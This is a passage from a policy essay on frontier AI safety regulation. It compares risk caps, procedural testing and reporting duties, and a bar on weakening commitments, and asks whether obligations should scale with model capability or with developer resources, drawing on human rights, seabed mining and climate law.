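A cap on risk addresses the danger most directly. Suppose every developer had to keep the yearly chance that its models cause a catastrophe below the same limit, such as 1 in 10,000. Any company could meet that limit by building less.

The first difficulty is that risks from different developers add up. Twenty developers, each exactly at the cap, would together create a risk of about 1 in 500 a year. A regulator could cap the total instead, but would then have to divide it among companies, including some that do not exist yet. A total cap also fails the test about rivals, because one reckless company could use up the whole allowance, and the careful ones would then have to stop work or ignore the cap.

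The greater difficulty is that nobody can check the number. Aviation authorities can set numerical targets for failures because engineers have decades of data on how often parts break. No such data exist for pandemics caused with AI. Even METR's reviewers, who read Anthropic's confidential report, could offer only a best guess. If a company estimated its risk at 1 in 20,000 and a critic at 1 in 200, both might be sincere. Stating the cap in words instead does not help much because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders then struggle to tell whether a company has kept to it.

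A government can enforce its own view of tolerable risk without stating a number. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Trump administration did something like this in June 2026, when it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. By August, ARI (2026) described such interventions as regular and their criteria as unspecified. Intervening this way can stop a dangerous release, but developers cannot plan for a limit they have not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it equally.

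A cap is therefore more useful as the goal of the scaling duties than as a fixed minimum. A company has to argue that it has met this goal.

### Duties to test, monitor and report

Procedural duties would require every developer to run a set of tests before anyone uses a new model, monitor any run in which a model can use tools, report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. Lawmakers already agree on much of this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American state laws and foreign laws share four core duties, which are to maintain a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Nearly all of these laws also require security measures, and most protect whistleblowers. As Young warned, consensus tends to produce a weak minimum, but a minimum that many governments accept is at least easy to extend to more companies.

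These duties do best on the test about rivals. OpenAI's monitoring protects the public from OpenAI's own models, and it would be just as useful if no other company did any monitoring. There is still a case for common rules across borders, since companies can move to wherever the rules are lightest. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compared nine policy areas and found strong benefits from international rules for model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management, among others.

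Most small developers could afford to meet a basic fixed minimum. A thirty-person company can file a report and run automated tests, and the cost of monitoring falls mostly on heavy users of computing power. But a company that size would struggle to run a months-long laboratory trial with volunteers. The minimum should therefore require only automated testing, and developers should have to run a trial when the automated tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability.

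Anyone can check whether a report exists, but checking whether monitoring works requires access to the company. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes the related criticism that OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation presents a sequence of steps as a list of obligations, without stating the prerequisites. A duty to undergo outside evaluation, for instance, achieves little until there are enough qualified evaluators. ARI would have the government do the evaluations first and gradually hand them over if a private market develops.

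Procedures alone do not limit risk. A company could test its model, discover that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, publish the finding and release the model anyway. It would help to bar developers from releasing a model while a required test is missing, and from continuing a run while a serious alert remains unexplained. This rule would not require anyone to measure risk. The smallest company could comply by waiting, and an auditor could check the logs. OpenAI's alert procedure since August 2026 already works roughly like the second half of the rule. The rule is a much weaker promise than the one Anthropic dropped. A company could still go ahead after its tests gave bad results, and only the scaling duties can address that.

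### A bar on unexplained weakening

The last candidate would let a company lower a protection only if it first published the change, the evidence for it, and the conditions for restoring the protection. Thirty days' notice would give outsiders enough time to object. In an emergency, the company could act at once if it explained the change within days and the change expired automatically.

This rule takes little effort to follow, and anyone can check for changes by comparing two versions of a document. A company could cite a rival's behavior as its reason for a change, but it would still have to give that reason. If a company weakened its practice without changing the text, it would still take an auditor to notice.

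A rule against weakening commitments binds some developers more than others. A company that has promised to test its models every month has to justify a move to quarterly tests, but a company that has promised nothing has no change to justify. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has the same problem, because each country chooses its own target and is supposed to go further with each new one, which is easiest for countries that started low. The rule therefore works only if all developers already share some duties.

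| Candidate | Binds all alike? | Can the smallest developer meet it now? | Can an outsider check it? | Does it survive a rival's breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses or systems | Yes | Yes, by abstaining | Visible conduct, yes; a model's abilities, rarely | Mostly |
| Cap on tolerable risk | Yes, if each company has the same cap | Yes, by building less, but it cannot prove it | No | Not if the cap covers total risk |
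| Procedural duties | Yes | Yes, if the tests are quick ones | Reports, yes; the rest only with inside access | Yes |
| Bar on unexplained weakening | No, it depends on earlier promises | Yes | Written changes, yes | Yes |

The best available fixed minimum combines the procedures (including the rule about missing tests and unexplained alerts) with the rule against unexplained weakening and a few narrow bans.

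### What poverty excuses

Human rights lawyers divide a state's duties into three kinds. A state must respect a right by not violating it, protect the right by stopping others from violating it, and fulfil the right by providing what people cannot get on their own. With the right to food, an army that burns a village's crops fails to respect the right, a government that lets a mining company poison the fields fails to protect it, and a government that has grain but lets people starve in a drought fails to fulfil it. Poverty is a good excuse mainly for the third failure, since it may explain why a government has no grain to hand out but not why its army burned a field.

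The Human Rights Council endorsed the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), but they create no new legal obligations. They leave all three duties with states and give companies only a responsibility to respect rights. A company should avoid infringing people's rights and deal with any harm it is involved in. It may also do good works, but these do not offset a failure to respect rights. By the same reasoning, a billion dollars of safety research would not make up for releasing a model that helps someone start a pandemic.

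States have to give these commitments legal force. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life obliges governments to regulate AI that might threaten humanity, even while scientists disagree about how likely the threat is.

Most promises in frontier safety policies are duties to respect, because the developer undertakes not to create a danger. The analogy with the Covenant is weakest here, because a developer without money can still comply by waiting. This difference is helpful for the floor, because a developer can rarely claim that it lacks the resources to comply, a claim that has troubled the minimum core since 1990.

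Waiting does not solve everything, because somebody has to guard a dangerous model's weights once it exists. A start-up that is running out of money still holds them, and its creditors might sell them. Deleting the weights is cheap, but few owners would do it willingly.

Deep-sea mining law addresses a similar problem. According to *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a mining contractor is supposed to guarantee that it has the money and technical ability to obey an emergency order promptly. If it doesn't give this guarantee, the state that sponsors it has to make sure that it does, or help the international authority to act. A developer could similarly have to show, before a large training run, that it can afford to secure the resulting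 model and shut it down.

Waiting also achieves little unless someone works on the problem in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of pause, one in which a company uses all its computing power to serve customers and one in which it moves the power freed from capability research into safety research. After the first kind, the company has earned money but is no closer to the safeguards it lacked. A poor developer may be able to afford only the first kind, and would then depend on safety research that richer companies publish.

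Some delays also harm other people. If Google had kept Gemini 4 Argon entirely to itself, the flaw it found in hospital software might have gone unrepaired. The duty should therefore allow limited release to vetted users when the safeguards are adequate for that group.

### Should duties follow the model or the company's means?

Under Principle 14 of the Guiding Principles, every company has a responsibility to respect human rights, but the means of meeting it may vary with the company's size and the severity of the harm. According to the official commentary, small companies may have less capacity and more informal procedures, but some "can have severe human rights impacts", which require corresponding measures regardless of the company's size. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. By that standard, a start-up whose model could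 help cause a pandemic may keep its paperwork simple, but it needs the same protection against misuse as a large company.

Climate law also uses both variables. Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, every country has to act on climate change, but some have to do more, both because they have contributed more to the problem and because they have greater means. "Capabilities" here means a country's money and technology, so it corresponds to developer capacity. A country's contribution to the problem is closer to model capability, because both concern the size of the danger.

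Kriebitz and colleagues give as a major example the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emissions limits only for industrialized countries. China had no limit although its emissions were growing fast, and the United States gave such exemptions as a reason for staying out. If poorer countries are fully exempt from a duty, the danger can grow where nobody has to control it.

The ITLOS opinion separated fixed duties from varying ones more carefully. It held that the general responsibilities of states that sponsor seabed mining are the same for rich and poor, because otherwise mining companies from rich countries would set up in poor ones to escape strict rules, and states would become sponsors "of convenience". The duty of precaution can be stricter for developed states, because its wording ties it to each state's capabilities, but the duty to follow the best environmental practices does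 not vary. The judges added that poorer states should receive help, including training.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the best argument for basing regulation mainly on a company's resources. They would regulate companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. They argue that triggers based on the model fail in several ways. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the usual thresholds for training compute. A trigger based on dangerous abilities gives companies a reason not to look for them. Other risks do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or a capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology might work with a weaker model that has it.

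Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would miss dangerous models built by companies behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer if such models spread. That is too large a gap for a policy on catastrophic risk. But their criticism of capability triggers is also right. Part of the answer is a fixed minimum that requires every covered developer to test. The policy could also treat a large untested model as dangerous until tests suggest otherwise, so that a company gains nothing by not testing.

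Separating duties by kind makes it easier to choose between model capability and developer capacity as the basis for scaling them. Safeguards against what a model could do should follow the model's capability, whoever owns it. Contributions to things that every developer needs, such as published safety research, shared tests and help for small companies, should follow developer capacity. These contributions are closer to fulfilling rights than to respecting them, and they need a separate justification because the Guiding Principles do not call for companies to fulfill rights. A fair justification is that the companies with the most resources do the most to set the pace of development, and so create much of the need for the research.

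### Four developers

As an example with invented figures, suppose a rich developer has revenue of $20 billion a year and a poor one has $20 million. The floor costs each of them $500,000 a year. Safeguards for a dangerous model cost another $40 million, and a weak model needs none beyond the floor. Each company also contributes 1 percent of its revenue to shared safety work.

| Developer and model | Floor | Safeguards | Contribution | Total | Share of revenue |
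|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, dangerous model | $0.5 million | $40 million | $200 million | $240.5 million | 1.2% |
| Rich, weak model | $0.5 million | None | $200 million | $200.5 million | 1.0% |
| Poor, dangerous model | $0.5 million | $40 million | $0.2 million | $40.7 million | 204% |
| Poor, weak model | $0.5 million | None | $0.2 million | $0.7 million | 3.5% |

A rich company with a dangerous model can pay the cost and release the model. A poor company with a weak model faces a noticeable but bearable cost. The other two cases, a rich company with a weak model and a poor company with a dangerous one, show why neither wealth nor danger is enough on its own.

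The poor company with the dangerous model owes about twice its revenue, so it cannot release the model yet. It could raise money, find a partner that already has the safeguards, or offer the model to a few vetted users at lower cost. If duties depended only on developer capacity, the company would owe $700,000 and could release the model.

If duties followed only model capability, the rich company with the weak model would owe $500,000, which it earns in about 13 minutes. Under the two-part policy it owes $200.5 million for a model that endangers nobody, which is the hardest result to defend. That seems fair if the company is training a more powerful successor or holds research worth stealing, but it would be unreasonable for a supermarket chain that once trained a small language model. The contribution should therefore apply only to frontier developers, and spending on AI research would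 be a better base for it than revenue. Using research spending would also cover a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but does not yet sell anything.

Another possible base is computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for minimum shares of a company's compute. In its example, 70 percent goes to customers and 25 percent to published safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. A milder version would take the safety share from customers without reducing capability research. Under either version, the amount of compute for safety grows automatically with the company. But someone has to decide what counts as safety research, and training that makes a model follow instructions better may make it both safer and easier to sell. Requiring publication helps because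 outsiders can then judge the work, though rivals can also use it.

The contributions could also pay for the kind of help the seabed judges wanted for poorer states. A tenth of the rich developer's $200 million would cover the entire floor for 40 small companies.

### Would the floor become a ceiling?

Chapman and Russell feared that governments would treat a low minimum core as all they owed, and companies have the same temptation. If a regulator checks only the fixed minimums, companies will mostly do no more than meet them. The scaling duties are the main protection against this, but outsiders find them harder to check than the minimums.

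Liability law can add some pressure to exceed the legal minimum. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on a 1932 American case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. With working radios, the crews could have heard the weather forecast and taken shelter. Few tugboat owners supplied radios then, but the court still found the tugs' owners liable, because a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires. A developer that met only the legal minimum could lose a lawsuit on the same reasoning. This is possible only if the law on frontier AI does not shield compliant companies from liability, and ARI wants any federal law to rule out such a shield. Even then, courts act only after the damage is done, and no developer could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

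The floor can also rise. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) suggested that regulators use the best commitments any company has made, along with other evidence, to inform standards for all companies. The peer ceiling in the SaferAI study suggests there is plenty of room to raise the floor this way. This approach might discourage ambitious promises, because a company's own experiment could become law. But a leading company may welcome a rule that requires its rivals to do what it already does.

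### Would fixed rules age?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with rules, such as a requirement to test models under a specified protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they create more uncertainty and cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties supervise companies closely, and adding rules over time.

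That advice still leaves room for a floor that consists largely of rules, with scaling duties that rely more on principles. It rests on stated assumptions, including that many safety practices are still immature and that regulators are better at judging what a company has done than at writing detailed instructions. These assumptions are convincing for safeguards, because nobody yet knows the best way to contain a model that resists control. They are much less convincing for procedures, because companies in many industries already know how to keep logs, report an accident within three days and give notice of a change. Schuett and colleagues also allow that some requirements could be rules from the start.

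Even a procedure can become outdated, as Anthropic found with its three-month testing schedule. The floor could fix the duty to test before release, while a yearly review sets the list of tests. The old list should stay in force until a new one replaces it. Otherwise, a company could escape the duty by delaying the review. Another technique is to read older rules in light of newer ones, as the ITLOS judges did with the seabed regulations. The older regulations asked only for the best technology available, while the newer ones required the best environmental practices.

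Definitions of who is covered will probably become outdated fastest. A model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026) tries to prevent this with two tests. A developer is covered if it conducts a training run above 10^26 operations, or if it develops or controls a frontier model, however little computing power that model took. The second test would cover an efficient newcomer that the first missed, although courts may have to decide what counts as a frontier model.

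### Would strict floors favor rich companies?

In the four cases, meeting the floor costs the poor developer 2.5 percent of its revenue and the rich one 0.0025 percent, a thousandfold difference. A large company might well lobby for an expensive floor to keep out competitors. Partly because of this worry, Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a high spending threshold, which would exempt start-ups and put less pressure on the market to concentrate.

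Exempting small companies creates a different problem, as the seabed judges recognized. A rich developer could move its riskiest project into a small affiliate. Lawmakers can prevent this by counting companies under common control together, as California does with revenue. That rule would not cover an independent start-up with a dangerous model, because the start-up really is small.

A better response is to make the fixed minimums inexpensive for small developers to meet. The second of the four tests already excludes any minimum that the smallest covered developer cannot manage. Principle 14 would let a company with thirty employees name one responsible person and use an outside hotline, while a large company would need a department. Larger companies' contributions could fund government testers to examine small developers' models free of charge.

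None of this would let the poor developer release its dangerous model, and the rich company could release a similar one next month. People who worry about a few companies controlling AI can fairly object to that. But a waiver for small developers would lead attackers to target the least protected model. A shared secure facility that stored and ran such models for their owners would help small developers compete while keeping their models protected, though its operator would gain considerable power over the companies that depended on it.
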